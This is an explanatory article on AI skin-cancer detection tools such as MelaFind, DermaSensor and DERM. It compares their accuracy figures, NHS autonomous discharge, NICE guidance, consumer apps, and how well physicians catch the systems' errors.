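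MelaFind, which is no longer on sale, gave dermatologists much less information. It took ten images of a mole at wavelengths from blue to near infrared and displayed either "positive" or "negative". The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) describes the trial behind its approval. The manufacturer aimed to show a sensitivity of at least 95% for melanoma, but specificity only had to exceed that of the study's dermatologists, which was 5.5%. These goals favoured false alarms over missed melanomas. MelaFind gave a positive result for 172 of 175 melanomas and other high-grade lesions (98.3%) and a negative result for 157 of 1,457 lower-risk lesions (10.8%). Dermatologists had already chosen all these lesions for biopsy, so the negative results for lower-risk lesions could have spared some patients a procedure.

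Among the lesions with a negative result, 1.9% were melanomas or high-grade lesions, which is almost exactly the threshold of the GP with the 50 to 1 ratio. But the figure is based on three missed lesions, and its confidence interval, from 0.5% to 5.3%, also includes her colleague's threshold. The rate was highest, at 18.7%, among the 155 lesions for which MelaFind gave no reading, compared with 11.7% among the positives. In the device's indications, the FDA asked dermatologists to re-evaluate such lesions carefully.

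DermaSensor, which the FDA (2024) authorised in January 2024, is for physicians who are not dermatologists. The physician touches a suspicious lesion with a fibre-optic tip, and the device analyses how the skin scatters white light. It prints "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and adds a score from 1 to 10 only in the second case. The FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, reports a trial on 1,579 lesions, 224 of them high-risk (cancers or severely atypical moles). The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%, while primary care physicians judging the same lesions without it had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. The device therefore flagged about 28 more high-risk lesions than the physicians did, but also about 450 more harmless ones, which is about 16 extra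 false alarms for each extra high-risk lesion flagged.

The FDA considered this acceptable because missing a cancer, particularly a melanoma, is a much greater risk than a false alarm, and because the device's result is only part of the evidence the physician uses. That view is reasonable, but accuracy figures alone cannot prove it. A GP whose local dermatologists have no free appointments might weigh missed cancers against false alarms differently.

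| Device | Result below the threshold | Result above the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEXI (at 3.0) | Score, with contributing features | Score, with contributing features | 93.7% | 75% |
| DermaSensor | "Monitor" | "Investigate Further" and a score from 1 to 10 | 95.5% | 20.7% |
| MelaFind | "Negative" | "Positive" | 98.3% | 10.8% |

These percentages do not show which device is more accurate, because the researchers tested them on different lesions and counted different diagnoses as dangerous. Results for a single product can also differ widely between studies. Clinical Trials Arena's *DermaSensor's skin cancer detection device helps clinicians in published study* reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60.7% for DermaSensor.

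The choice of lesions matters just as much for DERM+, from Skin Analytics, the London firm that makes the DERM system used in English hospitals. HealthDay (2026) reports the company's own study, in which clinicians had already selected every lesion for biopsy. DERM+ flagged 118 of 126 melanomas (a sensitivity of 93.7%) and cleared 117 of 479 harmless lesions (a specificity of 24.4%). If a clinic had cancelled the biopsy of every lesion that DERM+ cleared, it would have avoided 117 needless biopsies and missed eight melanomas, or about 15 avoided biopsies for each missed melanoma. If a missed melanoma is at least 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the clinic would have done better to biopsy everything. But more than half of the lesions in this study were malignant. Among ordinary referrals, harmless moles vastly outnumber melanomas, so the same program could clear many more of them for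 each melanoma it missed.

### Can the physician apply a different threshold?

With DEXI, a physician who makes the final decision can ignore the manufacturer's threshold and use her own. If she thinks 3.0 is too high a threshold for melanoma, she can treat 2.0 as suspicious, though she would need data like Barcelona's to know what she gains and loses.

If a device hides the score, a GP can overrule a result but cannot move the threshold. Every lesion below the cut-off gets the same result, so her reason for overruling it has to come from her own examination. According to DermaSensor, the company that makes the device, a lesion with a "Monitor" result in the trial still had a 3.4% chance of being malignant. If the first GP applies her 2% threshold to all the cancers the device looks for, she should refer every patient with that result. She would also refer every patient with an "Investigate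 Further" result, so the printed result alone would never change her decision. Her colleague, with a threshold of 4.8%, could follow the device. The 3.4% is an average over lesions of very different risk, and if the first GP had seen the scores, she could perhaps have sent home the patients with the lowest-risk lesions.

DermaSensor gives a score only to lesions above its cut-off. According to the company's DermaSensor evidence sheet, 5.9% of lesions scoring 1 to 3 were malignant, compared with 18.4% of those scoring 4 to 7 and 39.6% of those scoring 8 to 10. A physician who finds the device too cautious can therefore refer only the lesions with higher scores, but one who finds it not cautious enough has no scores for choosing which additional lesions to refer.

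Manufacturers have a respectable reason to hide scores, since a precise number can suggest more certainty than the measurement supports. When physicians scanned the same lesion twice with DermaSensor, scores from 1 to 8 repeated less than 37.5% of the time, according to the summary on Innolitics. But the measurement is still unstable when the score is hidden. Agreement between scans on a "Monitor" result was only 46%, so a patient could get a different recommendation because the physician scanned the mole again.

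### Training a model on the costs

Developers can also build the harm of different errors into the model itself. *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt. The researchers first trained an ordinary network on 10,015 images to estimate the probabilities of seven diagnoses. Three dermatologists then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties for every combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with amounts that depended on the type of cancer. A second network took the first one's probabilities and image features as its input. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn from the training images what reward to expect from each diagnosis. It then selected the diagnosis with the highest expected reward.

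On 1,511 new images, sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, mainly because the second network recognised melanomas that the first had classified as ordinary moles. Average accuracy across the seven diagnoses barely changed, from 77.8% to 79.2%.

The researchers also asked 89 dermatologists to judge images first without a model and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. The dermatologists recognised 62.4% of melanomas without a model, 69.4% with the ordinary model and 83.9% with the reward-trained one. They chose excision, the best treatment, for 70.1%, 73.4% and 86.4% of melanomas respectively. They could see every image and were free to ignore the model, so this is good evidence that value judgements built into a model's training can markedly affect decisions even when a physician reviews its output. However, the evidence comes from an online exercise in which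 every batch of ten images included two melanomas and no patients faced the consequences.

A plain threshold often did as well as reward-based training. Barata and colleagues collected thresholds and reward tables from ten specialists and compared the two methods. When the only options were to excise or dismiss, the threshold method excised 85.4% of melanomas and the reward-trained model 82.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When decisions followed the ordinary network's most probable diagnosis, 68.4% were excised. With local treatment as a third option, thresholds were clearly better, mismanaging 5.2% of malignant and precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward-trained model. The threshold rule gives a reason to expect the first result, because if the probabilities are sound and there are only two possible actions, the harm from each kind of error affects only where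 the cut-off lies.

Reward training did better when the options included monitoring. In a test on 524 high-risk patients who had 55 early melanomas in total, the specialists' median thresholds led to the excision of 14 melanomas, and 13 patients lost more than three harmless lesions. With the most cautious specialist's threshold, these figures rose to 27 melanomas and 98 patients. The reward-trained model led to the excision of 34 melanomas and the monitoring of 11 more, and 23 patients lost more than three harmless lesions. But it also put 3,045 harmless lesions under monitoring, each of which would need another appointment.

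A clinic can change a threshold immediately, but changing a reward table requires retraining the model. Reward training also combines the likelihood of melanoma with the harm of missing it, so a physician who disagrees with the values assigned to harms cannot easily separate the two. Physicians set those values in this study. Barata and colleagues suggest that physicians and patients should draw up reward tables together, since patients differ in how they weigh a scar against the risk of a missed cancer. Three years later, the Mayo researchers proposed a single DEXI cut-off for every patient, although a dermatologist who can see the score can lower the cut-off for someone who would rather have an unnecessary scar than wait and worry.

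## Melanoma systems whose results no physician re-examines

DEXI leaves the final decision to a dermatologist, but DERM, the Skin Analytics system, can be used without one. English hospitals use DERM for triage, to sort patients by urgency and take some of them off the urgent pathway. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a hospital may use DERM with a healthcare professional's review or as an automated tool. In automated use, patients whose moles DERM labels benign leave the urgent pathway without a physician looking at the pictures.

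### From the photograph to the discharge

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) covers the use of DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. A patient whose GP suspected skin cancer went to a photography hub, where a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant recorded the medical history, obtained consent and checked whether each lesion was suitable for DERM. The same person then photographed the lesion with an iPhone, taking one of the pictures through a dermoscopic lens attached to the phone. DERM analyses only that picture.

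Many lesions never reach the classifier. DERM takes up to three lesions per adult, and each must fit within a 15 mm lens. Staff have to exclude open ulcers, lesions a surgeon has already biopsied, lesions under hair, tattoos or scars, and lesions on the palms, soles, nails, genitals or mucous membranes. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, about 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible in the company's NHS data up to November 2023. A dermatologist assesses the ineligible lesions instead. In effect, a photographer or healthcare assistant makes the first decision about who needs a physician, and a mistake can be serious. DERM labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin as benign, and a panel that reviewed the errors concluded that the lesions had not been suitable for the service.

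DERM assigns each eligible lesion to one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma (a cancer still confined to the top layer of the skin), actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun damage), atypical mole or benign. It can report a class other than the most likely one. For example, if a lesion is probably a harmless warty growth but also crosses the threshold for melanoma, DERM reports melanoma. The thresholds in the two hospitals were fixed, with the aim of detecting at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, intraepidermal carcinomas and actinic keratoses.

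If DERM labels all of a patient's lesions benign, the patient is eligible for discharge, and in autonomous use the hospital discharges them straight away. NHS England says these patients receive their results with advice to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it keeps changing or worries them. If DERM gives any lesion another label, or if staff excluded a lesion, a hospital dermatologist looks at the photographs and decides whether to discharge the patient, arrange a biopsy or operation, or follow the patient up.

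When a hospital uses DERM autonomously, physicians review the lesions it flags as suspicious but not the ones it clears. DERM therefore provides decision support for suspicious lesions and makes the decision for cleared ones, so the errors that nobody reviews are missed cancers. Skin Analytics (2026) reports that DERM has found more than 25,000 cancers, all confirmed by a pathologist, but this count cannot include the cancers that DERM missed.

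### The same device with a second read

During the study in Birmingham and West Suffolk, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics reviewed the phone pictures and medical history of every patient whom DERM had marked for discharge, within 48 hours. The dermatologist either agreed or passed the case to a hospital dermatologist. This second read made DERM decision support for all its outputs, although its certification did not require the extra check. Skin Analytics replaced version A of DERM with version B in April 2022. The table gives the two hospitals' combined results.

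| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients DERM marked for discharge | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Discharges the second reader overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Overturned cases that the hospital dermatologist then discharged | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found among overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

The share of discharges overturned ranged from 36% to 49%, depending on the hospital and version. NICE's committee gives the range as 40% to 50%. The second reader found about one cancer per 130 cases reviewed with version A. With version B, the reader found no cancers, and Thomas and colleagues conclude that hospitals can safely stop the second read for low-risk lesions.

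The improvement between the versions is encouraging, but the data do not fully support the conclusion. Finding no cancer in 734 overturned cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 250. The other 1,049 patients went home because DERM and the reader agreed, and the researchers relied on none of them returning with a cancer within six months. A slow-growing melanoma could take longer to bring a patient back. Skin Analytics funded the study, took part in its design, analysis and the decision to publish, and employed three of the six authors.

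Hospital dermatologists did not discharge 464 of the 734 patients whom the second reader had kept on the urgent pathway under version B. Some were perhaps still waiting for a final decision, but others presumably needed treatment or follow-up for a condition other than cancer. Without a second read, these patients would have left the urgent pathway.

Keeping the second read takes a lot of dermatologists' time, however. In Birmingham, version B marked for discharge 41% of the patients it assessed, but only 25% were discharged at that stage after the second read. A consultant had to look at every case marked for discharge, and four in ten of those then also needed another dermatologist's time. A second reader who sees only the cases DERM labels benign can't remove any of its false alarms, so this kind of review can only add referrals.

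### NICE's conditional recommendation

NICE's committee at first recommended only further research on DERM. After objections, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, because the committee had found potential benefits and ways to manage the risks. NICE's *Recommendations* now allow hospitals to use DERM for adults on the urgent pathway while the company gathers evidence over three years. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and renumbered it from HTE24 to HTG746 without changing the recommendations.

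The committee had company data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 of them came from hospital services using a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome suitable for calculating sensitivity. In these data, DERM alone had a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. DERM may not have sent home all of the 5% of melanomas it missed. Thomas and colleagues counted a melanoma as missed if DERM gave it any other label, even that of another cancer, which would still have sent the patient to a dermatologist. If the company counted the same way, DERM sent home fewer than 5% of the melanomas it assessed.

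Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists in detecting skin cancer.

| Study | Sensitivity, DERM | Sensitivity, dermatologists | Specificity, DERM | Specificity, dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against teledermatology | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003, against face-to-face care | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. But neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, and the confidence interval for DERM in DERM-005 runs from 84.7% to 98.1%. Skin Analytics describes DERM as independently proven to perform at least as well as a face-to-face dermatologist, a stronger claim than NICE made. In DERM-003, DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than a dermatologist who saw the patient.

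NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone detected 95% of cancers, a healthcare professional's review could raise this to about 98% by finding about three of every five cancers that DERM had missed. The committee accepted that review could reduce missed cancers but was unsure how much of dermatologists' time it would take.

For most patients, the guidance lets the hospital choose whether to use a second read. NHS England suggests that a site consider starting with one and move to autonomous use once it has "local confidence" in how it uses DERM. One hospital can hardly gain that confidence from its own figures, though. West Suffolk recorded 68 cancers in about six months with version B. A system with 95% sensitivity would miss three or four of them and one with 98% would miss one or two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter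 test, in which DERM meets its sensitivity target for at least six months at two or more sites. Once the second read ends, the hospital also loses its best way to discover whether DERM has become less accurate.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) calls for data from the company on both autonomous and reviewed use. The March 2026 revision added this request to several parts of the plan, but it also moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from "essential" to supporting evidence. NICE could therefore recommend DERM for routine use without direct evidence on whether it misses more cancers than the dermatologists it replaces. The plan rates the existing evidence on that question as good but indirect.

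### Review for black and brown skin

NICE and NHS England ask for a second read throughout the three years if the patient has black or brown skin (types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin tone). A hospital that follows this advice uses the same software for decision support with these patients and for decision making with others.

The reason is a lack of data. Stakeholders told NICE that Black and Asian patients account for fewer than one in 200 skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. None of the participants in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% did in DERM-005. The company told NICE that DERM had missed no cancers in patients with these skin types, but this is weak reassurance when there are so few cancers to miss. Among the 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in Thomas and colleagues' study, DERM referred the only basal cell carcinoma, intraepidermal carcinoma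 and actinic keratosis. It cleared only 39 of 88 harmless lesions (44%), whereas version B, which assessed most of these lesions, cleared at least 70% across all patients. Patients with darker skin may therefore get more false alarms, although the numbers are small.

DERM's exclusions also affect patients with darker skin more, because their melanomas tend to appear on the palms and soles and under the nails, where DERM cannot be used. A dermatologist still sees those lesions.

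Skin Analytics maintains that DERM's certification covers autonomous discharge for every skin type, and that it offers the extra review to follow NICE's advice. Its *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that NICE's measures are guidance, which they can consider locally. So a hospital could decide against the review. It could also miss the review by accident, since staff must first record the patient's skin type. In Birmingham, where recording skin type was optional, it was missing for 63% of the lesions that version A assessed and 35% of those that version B assessed.

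### Autonomous discharge at two hospitals

Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London, who also led the earlier study of DERM, presented results from two hospitals at the autumn 2026 congress of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) in Vienna. The hospitals had stopped having clinicians review benign results before discharging patients. HealthDay (2026) describes the device they used as a class III AI system, Europe's highest class for medical devices. It is almost certainly DERM, which Skin Analytics calls the only AI certified in that class for autonomous use. The software first checked that each picture was dermoscopic and of adequate quality, then classified the lesion, giving priority to the more dangerous diagnoses.

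The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and 86% consented to an autonomous decision. The system's discharge rate was 37% at one hospital and 32% at the other, but after exclusions the hospitals discharged 31% and 25% in this way. Dermatologists who looked at photographs discharged another 24% and 25%. Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care, and 12% had routine follow-up, compared with 27% in standard teledermatology.

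Missed cancers were rare, and the researchers identified no harm to patients within the limited follow-up available. But no dermatologist had checked the patients who went home, so a missed melanoma would appear in the results only if the patient had already come back with it. The lower biopsy rate may mean that fewer patients had needless operations, or that patients in face-to-face care had more worrying lesions to begin with. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, paid for part of the study. Thomas declared in the 2023 paper that she was a clinical adviser to Skin Analytics and had received shares or share options in the company.

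The researchers estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face care, a 62% gain in capacity. That is about 20 minutes per patient, including the majority whom the system did not discharge. For autonomous discharges alone to account for this, each would have had to save more than an hour. Much of the gain must therefore come from clinicians assessing photographs instead of seeing patients, which hospitals can do without AI.

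### Specialist time

Supporters of autonomous use see saving specialists' time as its main benefit. In comments on NICE's draft, collected in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, Skin Analytics said that teledermatology still uses a dermatologist's time and that specialist training takes at least seven years. The company concluded that autonomous use was the only viable way to increase capacity. NHS England agreed that only automated AI could genuinely reduce the work of first assessments. A clinician at a hospital that had run a teledermatology service for seven years wrote that it still could not keep up and had more than 4,000 patients on its routine waiting list.

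By this argument, DERM can miss a few cancers and still leave patients as a whole better off, if autonomous discharge frees enough of dermatologists' time to find many others earlier. According to the company, about a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found in patients whose referrals were not urgent, some of whom wait up to a year. Dermatologists cannot see these patients while they are reviewing benign results. The size of the potential benefit is uncertain, because NHS England's estimate of cancers found through routine referrals was as high as 48%, while Thomas and colleagues put the figure for melanoma at about 25%.

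The benefit also depends on how hospitals use the time saved. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues studied public waiting-time data from 24 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) before and after they introduced an AI triage system. They found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. This is disappointing for NHS England, which had hoped that DERM would help the 120,000 urgent patients who waited more than 28 days in 2023/24. The study does not show whether patients with routine referrals benefited, because the 28-day standard does not cover them.

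The NHS is still expanding its use of DERM. Skin Analytics announced in October 2026 that all 18 trusts in the South East would start using it that autumn. The company's modelling suggests that the trusts could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, and save 13,500 consultant hours or 27,000 appointments a year. It also says that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If this is a negative predictive value, one in 200 discharged patients has a skin cancer, compared with about 12 in 200 of all urgent referrals. But if the 27,000 appointments correspond to 27,000 discharged patients, about 135 people a year would be discharged with a skin cancer and no second check, though most of these cancers would not be melanomas.

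### Objections from patients and dermatologists

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination, which they considered more thorough. They were especially worried about AI used without a professional's review because a missed skin cancer can kill. Satisfaction was high among 21 patients interviewed at four hospitals that used DERM, mainly because the assessment was quick, but some accepted AI only because a professional would check it. The 86% consent rate for autonomous decisions at the EADV hospitals is good evidence that most patients will accept them, but it does not show that the patients understood the risk. NICE's stakeholders and clinical experts wanted patients to receive information about accuracy and waiting times before choosing. A patient who can avoid AI only by waiting much longer may consent without preferring it.

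The lay members also feared that patients would not trust a clearance from AI alone and would go back to their GP. These visits would protect some patients whose cancer had been missed, but would use up some of the time the system had saved. Clear communication could reduce such visits, although an overly reassuring letter may also keep away someone whose mole has started to change.

Clinicians were more divided. Most of the 18 healthcare professionals interviewed at four trusts liked having a second read but could accept its removal if the evidence supported it. Some objected that DERM labels too many low-risk lesions as dangerous, which could lead to more biopsies. The lower biopsy rate at the EADV hospitals partly addresses this concern, since the hospital dermatologists who re-examined the flagged lesions evidently did not biopsy all of them.

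NICE's clinical experts doubted whether DERM would increase capacity overall, because it is trained to recognise only a few harmless conditions, whereas a dermatologist can diagnose many and advise on treatment at the same appointment. A patient with an inflamed patch of skin might leave the urgent pathway with no diagnosis and join the routine queue. One reply is that these patients never belonged in a cancer pathway, and that the time saved can go towards routine appointments. This is reasonable if hospitals do use the time that way, but the 464 patients whom hospital dermatologists kept under their care suggest that patients with a "benign" result often still need care.

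### Apps for the public

DERM assesses patients who have already seen a GP, and trained staff take the pictures. Someone who uses a phone app at home chooses the mole, takes the photograph and reads the result alone. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports on a survey of 420 dermatology apps available in Europe, 60% of them aimed at patients. When the reviewers searched again in 2026, they found 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer.

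Skin cancer apps whose results no physician re-examines can be unreliable. In a December 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, none of ten apps reached both 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. HealthDay reports that Elizabeth Zhang and colleagues gave each app two clinical pictures of every lesion. The lesions included 110 harmless ones and 83 cancers or precancers, including 20 melanomas. According to International Business Times Australia's *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test*, one app missed all 20 melanomas. The two apps that reached 90% sensitivity did so by labelling nearly every picture as concerning. At least one app cleared none of the harmless lesions.

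The researchers did not name the apps, so users cannot tell which to avoid. The apps may do even worse in ordinary use, because clinic staff took the photographs and people at home are likely to take poorer ones. Every lesion had also been biopsied, so a physician had already picked it out as worth testing, whereas a user at home might photograph a harmless mole and miss a melanoma elsewhere on the body. Earlier research had the same weakness. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a systematic review of nine studies published up to April 2019, found that clinicians, not the apps' users, had selected the lesions and taken the pictures.

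In 2019 a large Dutch insurer offered 2.2 million adults free access to SkinVision, an app that rates a photographed lesion as low, medium or high risk. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared the insurance claims of 18,960 users with those of 56,880 similar non-users. Over the first year, users were more likely to be diagnosed with cancer or precancer, but also with a harmless mole or growth (MDedge, *AI Skin Cancer Apps*, 2026). This does not show that the app found the extra cancers, since people already worried about a mole are more likely to download it.

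The same group therefore ran a randomised trial, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*, with 19,009 people. Three-fifths of them received free access to the app for a year. Skin cancer was diagnosed in 2.7% of this group and 2.3% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The melanoma rates were 0.26% and 0.31%. Claims for harmless lesions rose from 2.6% to 3.9%, and average costs from €47 to €63 per person. SkinVision helped fund the trial.

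MDedge reports that Marlies Wakkee, who led the research, was surprised by the result and suspects that simply joining the trial prompted people in the control group to have their moles checked. Trial participants were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a cancer or precancer as people who had not answered the invitation. The trial also had only about 54 melanomas, too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm, but the increase in care for harmless lesions is much clearer.

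### DERM Zero

Skin Analytics (2026) is moving its technology out of the hospital with DERM Zero, launched in June 2026, which analyses an ordinary smartphone photo taken without a dermoscopic lens. The company intends healthcare providers to offer it in GP surgeries, pharmacies and other community settings, and people cannot use it on their own at home. The company says that DERM Zero has European class III certification. It also claims that the system gives the same autonomous decisions as DERM and "dermatologist-level reassurance" without a clinician's second review.

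The evidence in the company's announcement comes from DERM's use in NHS hospitals, where trained staff photograph lesions through a dermoscope after a GP has referred the patient. A customer who walks into a pharmacy with a mole has neither a GP's referral nor trained staff to take the photographs, so DERM's sensitivity may not apply to DERM Zero. A high negative predictive value would not show that DERM Zero detects melanoma reliably either, because melanoma is probably rarer among pharmacy customers than among urgent referrals, and the value rises when the disease is rarer.

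A melanoma system whose results no physician re-examines could help people who would otherwise not have their moles checked. If it misses a melanoma, they may be little worse off than without it, and a correct warning could save their life. The risk is greater for someone who was about to see a GP and decides not to after a benign result.

### Can patients re-examine the result themselves?

Patients are partly equipped to re-examine an app's result. They can look at the mole again, and they can still see a doctor after a low-risk result. A woman who has watched a mole double in size over the summer has evidence that the app lacks, and she may be right to ignore a low-risk rating.

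But re-examination also requires the ability to recognise that the output is wrong, and most people cannot do this for a skin lesion. In a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology*, 2,345 Americans tried to identify skin conditions from pictures and case histories with the help of ordinary web tools, an AI prototype, or lists of possible diagnoses that dermatologists had prepared (ReachMD, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). Accuracy was 7.9% with web tools, 22.8% with the AI and 36.2% with the dermatologists' lists (Lutton, *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, 2026). People who used the AI were also more confident, but did not understand better what to do next. The cases were other people's and covered many conditions, so these figures don't measure how well someone judges a changing mole of their own.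 They do suggest that most people cannot pick the right diagnosis even with dermatologists' suggestions.

In a Dutch survey of 1,953 people, most of whom had used an app, respondents valued AI skin checks more when a dermatologist was involved, according to European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*.

A patient's own judgement does not count as re-examination, so an app that tells a user that a mole is harmless is being used for decision making, even if its small print advises seeing a doctor. A high-risk result, by contrast, usually leads the user to a GP, who examines the mole. The errors that go unreviewed are therefore false clearances, as with DERM in autonomous use. It is still unclear how often users act on a false clearance. Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their GP about a skin lesion whether they would still go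 after a low-risk result from the app, and half said they would not. The team is now studying what patients actually do.

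## Whether a physician's check catches the system's errors

Decision support rests on the assumption that a physician can tell when the system has wrongly cleared a mole, which most patients using an app cannot do. Suppose a classifier labels a melanoma benign and a dermatologist re-examines the case. To catch the error, she has to notice something in the mole that does not fit a benign result, trust her own judgment over the program's result, and arrange a biopsy or another appointment. If she fails at any of these steps, her check makes no difference and the patient goes home with the melanoma.

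The catch rate is the fraction of a system's errors that a physician corrects when re-examining the cases. If a classifier misses four melanomas and a dermatologist finds three of them, the dermatologist's catch rate for missed melanomas is 75%.

A physician's own skill limits how many of the system's errors she can notice. *Skin Cancer Diagnosis by Lesion, Physician, and Examination Type* reports that, without dermoscopy, experienced dermatologists recognise only 76.9% of melanomas and primary care physicians only 37.5%. Physicians probably catch an even smaller share of the melanomas that a program misses, because those tend to look harmless to people too.

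### Automation bias and its opposite

A physician who would have recognised a melanoma on her own may still give up her view when the program classifies it as benign. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the term to research on aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users of automated systems overlooking problems that the system fails to flag and acting on its incorrect advice. A dermatologist might miss a melanoma because she barely glances at a mole the program has cleared, or excise a harmless mole only because the program flagged it.

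The opposite error is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. If a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and dismisses a correct warning, the missed melanoma is her error, not the program's. Telling physicians to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but increase underreliance, since they do not know which advice is wrong. Many experiments therefore include both correct and incorrect advice, and record a physician's answer before and after she sees it.

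### Experiments with skin images

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest early experiment. Its 302 raters came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 GPs. They assigned each image to one of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a convolutional network. When they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

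Other ways of presenting the same network's results did not help. In some rounds the raters saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, which does not identify which of the seven diagnoses is right, although Tschandl and colleagues think it may suit deciding whether to biopsy. In other rounds the program retrieved similar images with known diagnoses, and the raters had to infer the answer from them. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the retrieved images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and came to ignore the images as the test went on.

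The least experienced raters gained the most, though the link between experience and gain was weak. They changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts benefited only when they were unsure of their first answer; their confident answers were usually right already.

The researchers then altered the network's probabilities for 155 raters so that a random incorrect diagnosis ranked highest. These raters had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output. Raters at every level of experience were vulnerable, including experts. They had all given their own diagnosis first, so the wrong output must have replaced some correct opinions. Newer networks are more accurate, but that does not make physicians any better at recognising a wrong answer.

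Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, with 50 GPs. They showed the GPs ten skin lesions with patient details, and then the output of a fictitious AI system, which was correct for eight lesions and wrong for two. The table gives the share of GPs who chose the right diagnosis and the right management, such as an urgent referral, before and after they saw the AI's output.

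| Output | Right diagnosis, before | After | Right management, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five everyday lesions | 73.6% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 90% |
| Correct, three unclear lesions | 37.5% | 54% | 44% | 62.5% |
| Wrong, cancer labelled benign | 60% | 34% | 76% | 46% |
| Wrong, harmless lesion labelled malignant | 32% | 10% | 32% | 4% |

On the two lesions the system got wrong, the GPs' correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% after they saw its output, and their correct management decisions fell from 54% to 25%. The number of GPs who would have managed the cancer correctly fell from 38 of 50 to 23. They caught the false alarm even less often, perhaps because an unnecessary referral seems safer than a missed cancer.

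The study tested each kind of error with only one lesion, so the exact percentages mean little. Most of the GPs had less than five years' experience, and 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the past year. Those who used one regularly were better at rejecting the wrong output. Three of the researchers worked for Skin Analytics, the maker of DERM, so they are unlikely to have set out to exaggerate the danger.

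A more recent experiment found the opposite problem. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, most of them recruited through the German professional association. For each of 24 images, the dermatologists moved a slider between "benign" and "malignant", saw the AI's advice and could then adjust their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made its advice wrong on five particular images.

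The dermatologists rarely changed their minds. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in only 10% of cases. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept the right answer in 85.6% of cases. Overall, the advice raised their accuracy by about one percentage point.

The scoring probably makes the dermatologists look more stubborn than they were. An answer near the middle of the slider counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to "unsure" after a correct warning got no credit, although in a clinic she might well have ordered a biopsy. Still, specialists seem less willing than GPs to follow the program. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience trusted and relied on the AI less.

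Other data support the finding that people tend to keep their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets from medicine and other fields, two of them on dermatologists judging skin lesions. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time, and those who disagreed with wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time.

### Errors that the physician and the system share

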